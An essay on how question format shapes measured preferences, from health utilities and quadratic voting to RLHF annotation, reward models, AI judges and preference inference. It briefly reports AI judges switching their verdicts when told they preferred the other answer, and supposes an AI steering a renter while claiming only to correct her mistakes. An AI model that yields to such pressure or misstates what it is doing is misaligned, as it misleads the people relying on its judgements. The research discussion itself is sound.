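| Willingness to pay | 14.5 | 29.4 |

The two treatments do about equal good by the standard gamble, but the second does nearly twice as much good as the first by the visual scale and just over twice as much by willingness to pay.

Krabbe and colleagues found that a simple power formula brings scores on the visual scale close to those from the gamble and the time trade-off. One formula that roughly fits their averages takes a score's distance from 100 as a fraction and raises it to the power 2.8 to get the new distance. For the painful state, which scored 31.1, the distance falls from 0.689 to 0.35, so the new score is about 65. The mild state's score rises from 68.2 to 96, close to the gamble's 96.2. The fit is poorer for the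 severe state, which gets 27 instead of 34. Krabbe and colleagues take the match as support for using the visual scale, which was also the most reliable method.

The formula can convert one method's averages into another's, but it doesn't show which gaps are the right size. It may also be a poor guide to individuals, whose values for the painful state had a standard deviation of more than 20 points under both the gamble and the time trade-off. There are also reasons to distrust each method. Someone who dislikes gambling will demand better odds before giving up a guaranteed state of health, which makes that state look better than it is. On the visual scale, people may spread their answers along the line regardless of how far apart the states are. The students also placed the states side by side on the scale but valued them one at a time by the other three methods, which could explain some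 of the difference.

The pattern is common. *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer* found lower values with visual scales than with the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In *Valuing health states*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues (1996) argue that the gamble and the trade-off both rest on assumptions too restrictive for either to be a perfect stand-in for utility, and that researchers might instead choose between them by how well they perform.

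### Ratings and quadratic votes

Another weakness of thermometers and agree–disagree scales is that a person can call every political issue extremely important without giving anything up. Quadratic voting limits this by giving each person a budget of credits to spend on votes. A person can buy several votes on one issue, but n votes cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

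Suppose Ines has 10 credits to spend on the bus stop and bin collections, and cares three times as much about the stop. If each extra vote on an issue is worth the same to her, she does best to buy three votes on the stop for 9 credits and one on the bins for 1. Her votes are then in the same 3:1 ratio as her concern for the two issues. If every vote took one credit, she would do best to put all ten on the stop, and the town would learn only which issue she cared about more.

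Charlotte Cavaillé, Daniel Chen and Karine Van der Straeten reported that, in surveys of Americans, quadratic votes were better than ordinary scales at identifying people who would take some trouble over an issue. Behaviour is a useful test because two questionnaires could agree with each other without predicting what people do. But equal budgets don't make the votes comparable between people. Martin will spend all his credits even if he cares less than Ines about everything on the list. Adding an issue that Ines cares about more than buses would also reduce her votes on the stop, even though her feelings about it hadn't changed.

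### Practice and discovered preferences

The methods may disagree mainly because people are new to them. Most participants answer questions about unfamiliar bets only once. Plott, who had tried with Grether in 1979 to eliminate preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need to discover them. Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* quotes him as saying that people start with "limited awareness" of their surroundings and of the consequences of their acts, and learn through "repeated choices, practice, incentives (feedback)". On this view, people's first answers are poor measures of preferences they already have.

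Some evidence suggests that preferences become more consistent with practice. In 1996, James Cox and Grether had people bid for gambles in an auction that they repeated five times, with feedback after each round. By the last round, the usual imbalance between the two kinds of preference reversal had disappeared. John List gave people at sports-card shows one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half should accept. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had, but professional dealers swapped about half the time. The dealers might always have been less attached to their possessions, so List later gave some collectors extra trading experience, which made them more willing to swap.

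Kim and Hoffman tested a simpler kind of experience by letting 42 people watch a P-bet and a $-bet played ten times each before making any decisions, while 35 others went straight to the questions. Leaving out ties, among people who chose the P-bet, 9 of the 16 who hadn't watched (56%) priced the $-bet higher, compared with 7 of the 26 who had watched (27%). With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

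The prices also make it hard to tell what people had discovered. The P-bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. Among people who chose it, those who hadn't watched asked an average of $3.94 for it, close to its expected value of $3.86. Those who had watched asked $5.16, although the bet could never pay more than $4. A few very high answers may have pulled up that average. Still, the prices of those who had watched agreed better with their choices but were further from any sensible value of the bet.

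Kim and Hoffman think watching stopped people from giving too much weight to the small chance of losing $1. That would explain a rise from below towards $4, but the group that hadn't watched was already there.

Feedback can also create new inconsistencies. Kim and Hoffman cite a 2009 experiment by Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer, in which people saw the bets played after each round of decisions. Those who had chosen the $-bet came to price it below the P-bet, the opposite of the usual reversal. They may have been reacting to seeing a bet they owned lose, as $-bets usually do.

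### Finding a value or adopting one

Graham Loomes, Starmer and Robert Sugden proposed a different reason why answers settle down in repeated markets. They found that people's bids in auctions for lotteries moved towards the previous round's price, an effect they called shaping. People who shape their bids adopt a value from the market, whereas Plott's hypothesis says that the market helps them find their own.

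People who are discovering what something is worth to them can give the same series of answers as people who are following the market price. Suppose someone bids £10 for a lottery ticket, then £8, £7 and £6.50. They may be closing in on a true value of £6, or they may have no value in mind and be moving halfway towards a market price of £6 each round. Smaller changes from round to round, less disagreement between bidders and fewer reversals are consistent with either explanation.

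An experimenter could distinguish following the market from discovering a value by changing the market price. With a price of £12, a person following the market would go from £10 to £11, £11.50 and £11.75, while a person discovering a value would still end up near £6. Ariely and colleagues' auctions for an unpleasant noise came close to this test, and each group's bids settled around a different level. In the Amsterdam experiment with wine, people's valuations also moved towards the average of the group they had traded with. Following the group can be reasonable for wine, since other people's bids are some evidence of its quality, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a noise will bother you.

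Pressure to be consistent has the same limitation. Someone who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher can remove the conflict by changing either the choice or the prices. Either change would stop a trader from exploiting the inconsistency, but the two imply opposite preferences. List's experiments avoid some of this difficulty, because a dealer who swaps freely no longer gives weight to which item he happened to receive. But his willingness to swap doesn't show how much he values either item.

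People who have experienced something may value it differently from people who haven't, but the difference doesn't by itself show that the inexperienced are mistaken. *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer* reports that patients gave states of health higher values than the general public did, and it mentions three possible explanations. People who haven't been ill may imagine illness as worse than it is, patients may have adapted to their illness, or patients may have come to use the scale differently. Similarly, if the town tried out the bus stop for a month and Ines's rating fell from 90 to 50, she might have overestimated the noise, got used to it, or started comparing it with something worse. Her 90 would have been a mistake only if she had overestimated the noise.

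## How the question shapes the human feedback that trains AI systems

The people whose judgements train AI models rarely have a month to try the options or a chance to answer again by a second method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator typically reads a prompt and two answers to it, picks the better one and moves on to the next pair. Developers use many thousands of these choices to estimate how good any answer would be, including answers that nobody has judged. If the way of asking influences the choices, it also influences the trained model.

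### From choices to a reward

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard procedure. A developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a number. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' numbers into a predicted probability that an annotator will choose the first. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, added up over all the recorded choices:

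penalty = −ln(predicted probability of the answer the annotator chose)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0. The formula then predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together. Once the reward model predicts choices well, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

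Often only one person judges a given pair of responses, so the developer never observes how often people in general would choose one over the other. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from judgments of similar pairs.

As Whitfill and Slocum pointed out, choice rates can give a corrected spelling mistake the same importance as corrected medical advice, and the next step of training makes the problem worse. If people choose each corrected answer over the original 98% of the time, each correction adds ln 49, or about 3.9, to the reward. Developers then train the language model to raise its average reward across all prompts. A version that fixes spelling mistakes in two answers gains 7.8 in total, while a version that corrects one piece of dangerous advice gains 3.9, so training favours the version that fixes the spelling.

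This matters only if one model can't make every improvement at once. Whitfill and Slocum tested this by tracking 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from choices without a separate reward model. The overall fit improved, but the fit on 27 of the comparisons was worse than at the start, so training trades some prompts off against others. They also prove that choices alone can't always settle such trade-offs correctly, but the proof doesn't establish how often errors occur in practice.

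### Ratings against comparisons

A score from 1 to 7 gives some indication of how good an answer is, so ratings might be an alternative to comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two methods rank answers in the same order. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. Thirteen people rated the answers one by one, and thirteen others compared them in pairs and could call a pair equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, also did both tasks.

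They reported that the two methods conflicted in about 60% of cases, for people and AI alike. Most of these conflicts involved a tie:

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41% | 42% |
| Tie by one method only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

When one method produces a tie and the other produces a winner, the conflict is mild. Most answers were rated above 4, so two answers could easily get the same rating even if people preferred one when they saw both. When neither method produced a tie, people preferred the higher-rated answer in comparisons about two thirds of the time.

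The 60% also includes ordinary differences between people, because different people did the ratings and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured these differences separately by scoring one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives about 63%, so changing the method caused no more disagreement than changing the person. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of the method's effect, though the method may still have had some, because the pooled verdicts of two groups should agree more often than one person agrees with a majority.

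Another test kept the same scale and changed only how the answers were presented. When annotators rated the two answers side by side, the order differed from the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, again counting ties. Some of these differences must come from people's inconsistency. Hsee's students also valued dictionaries differently when they saw two at once.

The method of evaluation also affected whether training on comparisons looked clearly better than training on ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts. People then compared the picks with a stronger model's answers. The picks based on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, those based on ratings 39.2%, and random picks 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the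 two sets of picks were nearly equal, with gains of 4.3 and 5 points over random picks.

### What annotators think the question is

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied question wording in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants a simple driving game, including how many points each event was worth, so they knew what participants were supposed to value. Participants then chose between pairs of short drives. For example, if each move loses a point, a coin earns one and the destination earns 50, one car might pick up a coin while driving away from the destination, while another drives straight towards it but finds no coin. The first car has scored more so far, but the second has driven better because it has moved towards the 50 points.

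Three groups of nine people each answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly towards the drives with more points (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making shifted them towards the better driving, but that shift could be due to chance. In a version of the game with random tunnels, where ten people answered each wording, a question meant to draw attention to where the car would end up had no significant effect of that kind, but it did make people favour good decisions.

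Displaying a number had a clearer effect. One group of about 40 people saw how many points each drive had scored, and another saw how far each fell short of the best possible driving. Nobody told them to use these figures, but each group's choices shifted towards the drives that did better on the figure it saw.

The wordings aren't strictly equivalent, so different answers to them don't violate procedure invariance. But someone asked only "Which do you prefer?" has to decide what the question means, and the developer doesn't know what they decided. People may also answer a different question on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

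Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training annotators to choose in the way that the learning algorithm assumes. In the game, this mostly led to better reward models, which they could verify because they had set the points themselves. Answers about medicine or politics have no preset points to check against, so if training made annotators' choices fit the algorithm's formula better, the better fit might mean only that they had learned the formula.

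### Asking the same annotator twice

Asking the same person the same question again avoids the main weakness of Bansal and colleagues' test. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people's answers to a political question had little relation to their answers months before, which suggested that they had no view. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option.

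Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four ways to check human feedback for consistency. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks would reveal that two annotators understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting. Both could answer consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in preference.

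Most widely used feedback datasets contain no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose two that contain some. In PRISM, people score the answers of AI models, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs.

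In 44 of the inconsistent cases the prompt and the answer were exactly the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by likely cause:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases). One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases). An annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.
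- Failures of measurement (4 cases). An annotator gave 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.
- A real but unsettled view (1 case). The scores were 63 and 85 for an answer that agreed with a political statement.

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a small group of cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores disagreed, not 57% of all annotations. They call an inconsistency a non-attitude when the text offers no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude more or less follows from the definition.

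In the PluriHarms data, annotators sometimes gave very different harm scores to prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in more technical language. In four other pairs, one prompt should have scored as more harmful than the other, but annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 8% of 392 cases. With only seven pairs, these rates may reflect the particular prompts as much as annotators in general.

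Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and because they vary with wording and content. This argument is more convincing for the role model than for the greeting. People may well be less attentive to trivial content, and someone who passes an attention check can still click anywhere the third time they see "Hello". The cause matters because developers can screen out inattentive annotators or pay them better, whereas careful annotators who have no view need a way to say so.

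A developer could also keep everyone's answers and estimate how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that statistical models can do this, but object that such models treat answers with no preference behind them and answers that depend on the wording as differing only in how much noise they contain. In their view, the first kind is useless, but the second is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. Estimating reliability also requires repeated questions, which few datasets have.

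### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't random noise around a common average, because such noise wouldn't make people more lenient.

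The scale may account for part of the link between harsh scoring and consistency. An annotator who scores every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can never differ from their own earlier score by 15 points, but one who scores them around 60 easily can. Harsh scorers would therefore look consistent however they chose their scores. Some verdicts would also flip if a developer removed the same number of annotators at random, especially when only a few people judge each prompt, so the 18.6% needs comparing with that rate.

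The new verdicts aren't obviously better, either. A developer who drops the inconsistent annotators gets a stricter definition of harm, but the lenient annotators may have had reasons for their leniency as well as trouble with the scale. Characteristics such as demographics and ideology predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

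### Defending the answer they rejected

Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice, also occurs when people compare AI answers. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each of them compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, Wu showed them the selected answer alone on a new page and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

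One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to share the name "morning star" with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because Wu made each swap after the person had chosen, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored the real choice. The participants also couldn't see the two answers together when they explained themselves. Wu's 95% interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four.

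People's explanations suggest that many of them had a reason for their choice. Of the 182 explanations that raised no objection, 69 drew on the answer the person had chosen, 42 drew on the one shown in its place, and 71 were too vague to trace. AI raters did most of this sorting, with some human checking. So in over a third of the unnoticed swaps, people seem to have remembered why they made their choice without realising that the text in front of them was different. The experiment is mainly a warning to developers who ask annotators to explain or confirm their choices as a quality check.

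Wu's participants compared pairs of answers from a public dataset that already recorded which answer an earlier annotator had preferred. They agreed with those records only 56% of the time, where random choices would have agreed 50% of the time.

To test how much wrong choices matter, Wu randomly reversed some of the preferences in the same dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the choices reversed, a small reward model ordered only 0.9 percentage points fewer test pairs correctly. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers was much more sensitive to errors. It halved when about 16% of the choices were wrong for the small model, and about 33% for a larger one.

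Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random mistakes by annotators can shrink the apparent strength of a preference long before they change its order. Suppose annotators would choose A over B 90% of the time, which implies a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between their scores. If one choice in five is reversed at random, A appears to win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A still ranks higher, but the gap falls to about 1.05, less than half its original size. A developer who checks only the order will hardly notice the mistakes.

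Annotation mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, since people are most likely to waver over close pairs. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. When Wu reversed half of all choices at random, which left nothing to learn, the reward model still ranked the answers and tended to put longer ones higher.

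### Asking for the strength directly

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators what they would pay for the better answer. Their five annotators were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and the payments were hypothetical. Naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. The prices included 6.34 for a list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

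Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer with enough of these prices will always end up with the best available model. But the proof assumes that each price equals the true difference in utility between two answers, and experiments on pricing give many reasons to doubt that.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested the prices against annotators' overall judgements of models. They described two imaginary models that differed on just three prompts, collected choices and prices for each prompt, and asked the annotator which model was better overall. A procedure that used the prices picked the model the annotator judged better in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for one that used only the choices. In the 48 cases where the two procedures disagreed, the one using prices was correct 92% of the time and the one using choices 33%. Annotators may have remembered their prices when they judged the models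 as a whole, which would make the prices look more accurate than they are. This is still better evidence than the 56% fall in error at predicting other prices, because an overall judgement is not itself a price.

The advantage was smaller in a full training run. The model trained on prices favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, and the model trained on choices did so in 51.1%. When pairs with higher prices counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the price-trained model did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Whitfill and Slocum intended it to give up some accuracy on style in exchange for accuracy on substance. Neither model was far above chance overall.

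Annotators may also use money differently. To make their prices comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by the standard deviation of all that person's prices. Suppose two annotators, Priya and Tom, each price a spelling correction and a correction of dangerous medical advice. With only two prices, the standard deviation is half the difference between them:

| | Spelling | Medical advice | Standard deviation | Spelling, rescaled | Medical advice, rescaled |
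|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | $2 | $10 | $4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Tom | $20 | $100 | $40 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Priya, after an anchor | $6 | $10 | $2 | 3 | 5 |

If Priya and Tom feel the same about both corrections but Tom thinks in larger sums, the division completely removes that difference in scale. It would also remove the effect of an early number that had raised all his prices in proportion, as in coherent arbitrariness.

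The division doesn't remove an anchor that affects only one item. Suppose the text with the spelling mistake mentions a $50 subscription, and that number leads Priya to offer $6 for the correction instead of $2. Spelling now counts for 60% as much as the medical advice, up from 20%. The division also distorts the score for the medical advice, which doubles even though her price for it hasn't changed.

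Now suppose that Tom's prices are higher because he is ill and acts on the medical advice he gets, so good answers matter ten times as much to him. His rescaled scores are still 0.5 and 2.5, the same as Priya's. Differences in how much people care and differences in how they use money both multiply a person's prices, so the division removes both.

Whitfill and Slocum can accept this loss because their theory concerns a single preference, which they take to be the developer's, and doesn't try to weigh people against one another. The five annotators in effect stand in for the developer, and it would be reasonable to want them to count equally. But they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, so the choice of annotators matters. They also received bonuses for agreeing, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

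For a developer who wants a model to serve many people, giving everyone the same spread is a decision about fairness, not a measurement. Quadratic voting involves a similar decision, because everyone gets the same number of credits. If the town rescaled its residents' payments in this way, Martin could no longer outweigh Ines just by thinking in larger sums, but neither could show that they had more at stake.

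### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human annotators, but the models' answers also depend on whether they are asked to rate responses or compare them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons produced opposite winners less often than people's did, but mainly because more of its answers were ties. In a smaller test of GPT-4, the two methods gave different results for half of the pairs.

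Wu told fifteen AI judges that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was in view, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Without the earlier reasoning, the rate for one model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 52%. The typical judge switched 91% of the time when told that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Newer models may be harder to sway.

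Forcing an AI model to choose can also hide indecision. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to rank values such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large model, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When the models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. The study tested the models' own priorities rather than their judgments of answers, but a model that has to pick the better answer could be just as undecided.

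Better training might produce a judge that gives the same rating however the developer words the question or sets the scale. But even if it always rated the medical error ten times as serious as the spelling mistake, the developer would still need evidence from people that ten is the right number.

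## Whether there is a fact for an AI system to recover

There can be evidence that ten is the right number only if a right number exists. The judges may have had only a rough sense that the medical error was worse, or they may have arrived at ten because a form asked them for a ratio. In either case, the developer could choose a sensible number, but there would be no correct one to discover. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about which of these situations is typical, and how an AI system should measure preferences depends on who is right.

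### Subtracting the error

If there is a definite minimum payment Ines would accept for living with the bus stop, and her answers differ from it for known reasons, the town's system should estimate the distortions and remove them. Economists call this preference purification. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach in behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Its supporters assign each person stable, consistent preferences that don't depend on context, and treat any choice that departs from them as a mistake. They believe this respects people's own goals because it corrects only how people pursue those goals.

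In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for correcting the biases that prospect theory describes, such as giving losses more weight than gains. For example, it would lower Ines's asking price by the amount her dislike of losses had raised it. But the correction is only as accurate as the model of error behind it. Chapman and colleagues found no relation between people's loss aversion and the gap between their selling and buying prices, so the same correction could move some people's answers further from the truth. Shubatt and Yang avoid such corrections by comparing only answers to equally difficult questions, but their method never recovers exact values.

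Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the picture of a person behind all this. They argue that purification implicitly imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. An example of Thoma's shows why that is hard to believe. A renter compares three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
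| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she takes whichever flat is better on more counts, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. An inner rational agent would have a consistent ranking, so at least one of these choices would go against her better judgement. That does sometimes happen, but she may have no settled view of how much commuting an extra room is worth.

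Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that defenders of purification don't need to assume an inner agent. They can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, without making a claim about how the person reasons. On this version, purified preferences are the ones the renter ought to have, given what she cares about, whether or not she already has them.

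Thoma accepts this as the most plausible version, and grants that people ought to be consistent in the way expected-utility theory requires. Her objection is that a duty to be consistent often doesn't settle how. She uses a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, with prizes that depend on a draw from 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
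| 1 to 89 | €250m | €250m | nothing | nothing |
| 90 to 99 | €1,250m | €250m | €1,250m | €250m |
| 100 | nothing | €250m | nothing | €250m |

Many people choose B over A but C over D. Tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever lottery a person picks within each pair, so under expected-utility theory they should make no difference. The remaining tickets pay the same in A as in C, and the same in B as in D, so a person should choose either B and D or A and C. Someone who chose B and C can become consistent by taking less risk in the second choice or more in the first, and there may be nothing about them that makes one change more faithful than the other.

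Thoma argues that even if people ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that we can measure their welfare precisely. Analysts who make this inference tend to rely on their own values where people's preferences are imprecise. According to Thoma, some assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods that correct for prospect theory impose risk neutrality. An AI system that did the same might steer a renter towards one flat and report that it was only correcting her mistakes.

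### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

Even if everyone had precise preferences, an AI system would have to infer them from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough, even for a system that could perfectly predict what a person would do in every situation. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which gives a number to everything a person might do according to how much they want it, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

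behaviour = planner(reward function)

The system observes only the left-hand side. Suppose Ines refuses £40 a month to live with the bus stop and accepts £60. All of these explanations fit:

| What Ines wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| At least £50 a month if she has to live with the stop | She picks the better option |
| To refuse £40 and accept £60, for their own sake | She picks the better option |
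| Nothing in particular | She refuses £40 and accepts £60 whatever she wants |
| To accept £40 and refuse £60 | She always picks the worse option |

Even if the system asked about a thousand more sums, each row could be extended to include her answers, and the rows would still imply different actions. If Ines always picks the worse option, a system meant to help her should accept £40 on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever such a system does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

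Most people would find the last three rows absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ines's behaviour. The absurd ones need only that information and a few extra lines, such as "she wants whatever she does", so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing all the signs in a sensible explanation, so that Ines wants the opposite and always chooses badly, also makes it hardly any longer.

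A realistic account of a person must also include the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number moves her price for wine, and how far for chocolates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it longer than the absurd accounts. The proof about the absurd accounts also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account was a single character.

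The result also matters when all the explanations are sensible. Suppose a student's price for a bottle of wine is always $10 plus a quarter of the last number she saw, so she gives $15 after seeing 20 and $30 after seeing 80. The wine may be worth $10 to her, with every number pushing her price up. It may be worth $22.50, with numbers below 50 pushing her price down and numbers above 50 pushing it up. Or seeing a higher number may make her want the wine more, in which case there is no error to subtract. Whatever number she sees, all three accounts predict the same price. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that draws on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. A system that initially considered $10 nine times as likely as $22.50 would still do so no matter how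 many prices she gave.

People do work out what others want, though, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system could use such assumptions too. It could start by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer, with some random mistakes, and then adjust that model to account for systematic errors.

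How a person reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob is betting as though he has them. Alice matches his bet, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. If she is going by the odds, she expects to win and presumably wants the money, but if she is going by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and perhaps wants to flatter him. An observer who could see that she calculated the odds would know that the first explanation was right. But identifying which process in her brain was the calculation requires further interpretation.

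The proof therefore counts against claims that a system has discovered a preference from behaviour alone. It doesn't show that corrections based on modest assumptions are usually wrong. A system could report that the wine is worth $10 to the student if an anchor can only raise a price, or $22.50 if a middling anchor has no effect, and give its reasons for believing one of those assumptions.

### A range instead of a number

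Thoma concludes that when a person's attitudes are vague or unsettled, their welfare is itself indeterminate within a range. She describes two sources of vagueness. First, the thing a person wants can be vague. If a renter wants a tasteful flat, replacing one golden door handle will never turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, but replacing enough fixtures will. Second, a person may know exactly how large a flat is and how long the commute takes, but have no exact rate for trading size against commuting time.

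Having no exact rate for trading space against commuting is different from being indifferent. If two flats were equally good, making one slightly larger would make it the better flat. Someone with only a rough idea of the rate may be unable to choose between two flats, and still be unable to choose after one gains a square metre. A system that recorded her as indifferent would wrongly predict that any small improvement to one flat would make her choose it.

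Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, devised a way to measure such ranges with real money. They gave 175 people a P-bet with a 70% chance of 24 Chinese yuan and a $-bet with a 25% chance of 80 yuan. People compared each bet with a series of sure sums. For each sum, they could either pay 0.10 yuan to choose between the bet and the sum themselves, or let a computer choose at random for free. A person's range for a bet is the set of sums for which they let the computer choose.

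Someone with an exact value would also leave some decisions to the computer, to save the ¥0.10 fee. Choosing the better option instead of a random one gains half the difference between them on average, so paying the fee is worthwhile only if they differ by more than ¥0.20. If people care only about the money, someone with an exact value would therefore use the computer over a range of sums at most ¥0.40 wide. The average range was ¥1.35 wide for the P-bet and ¥4.74 wide for the $-bet, or about 8% and 24% of what each bet pays on average. Nearly two thirds of participants used the computer at least twice in one of the tasks, which included a version with chances of winning instead of sure sums. People who had reported being unsure over a wider stretch of sums also tended to have wider ranges.

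Many people, then, apparently know that they have no exact value. But the range doesn't fully describe how people value a bet, because many people's single valuation fell outside their own range. In an earlier part of the experiment, participants chose between each bet and various sums without the option of using the computer, and Shi and colleagues calculated a single value from those choices. Of the 84 people with a range for the $-bet, 36 had a single value above it and 8 had one below it. For the P-bet, the single value fell outside the range for 10 of 47 people.

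Direct choices did not fit well either. People chose between the two bets nine times. Anyone whose ranges for the two bets didn't overlap should have chosen the same bet every time, but of the 119 such people, including those who had no range at all, 60 switched at least once. When Shi and colleagues simulated the experiment assuming that the same uncertainty lay behind choices and valuations, the standard preference reversal was at most 1.67 times as common as the opposite one, compared with more than nine times as common among the real participants.

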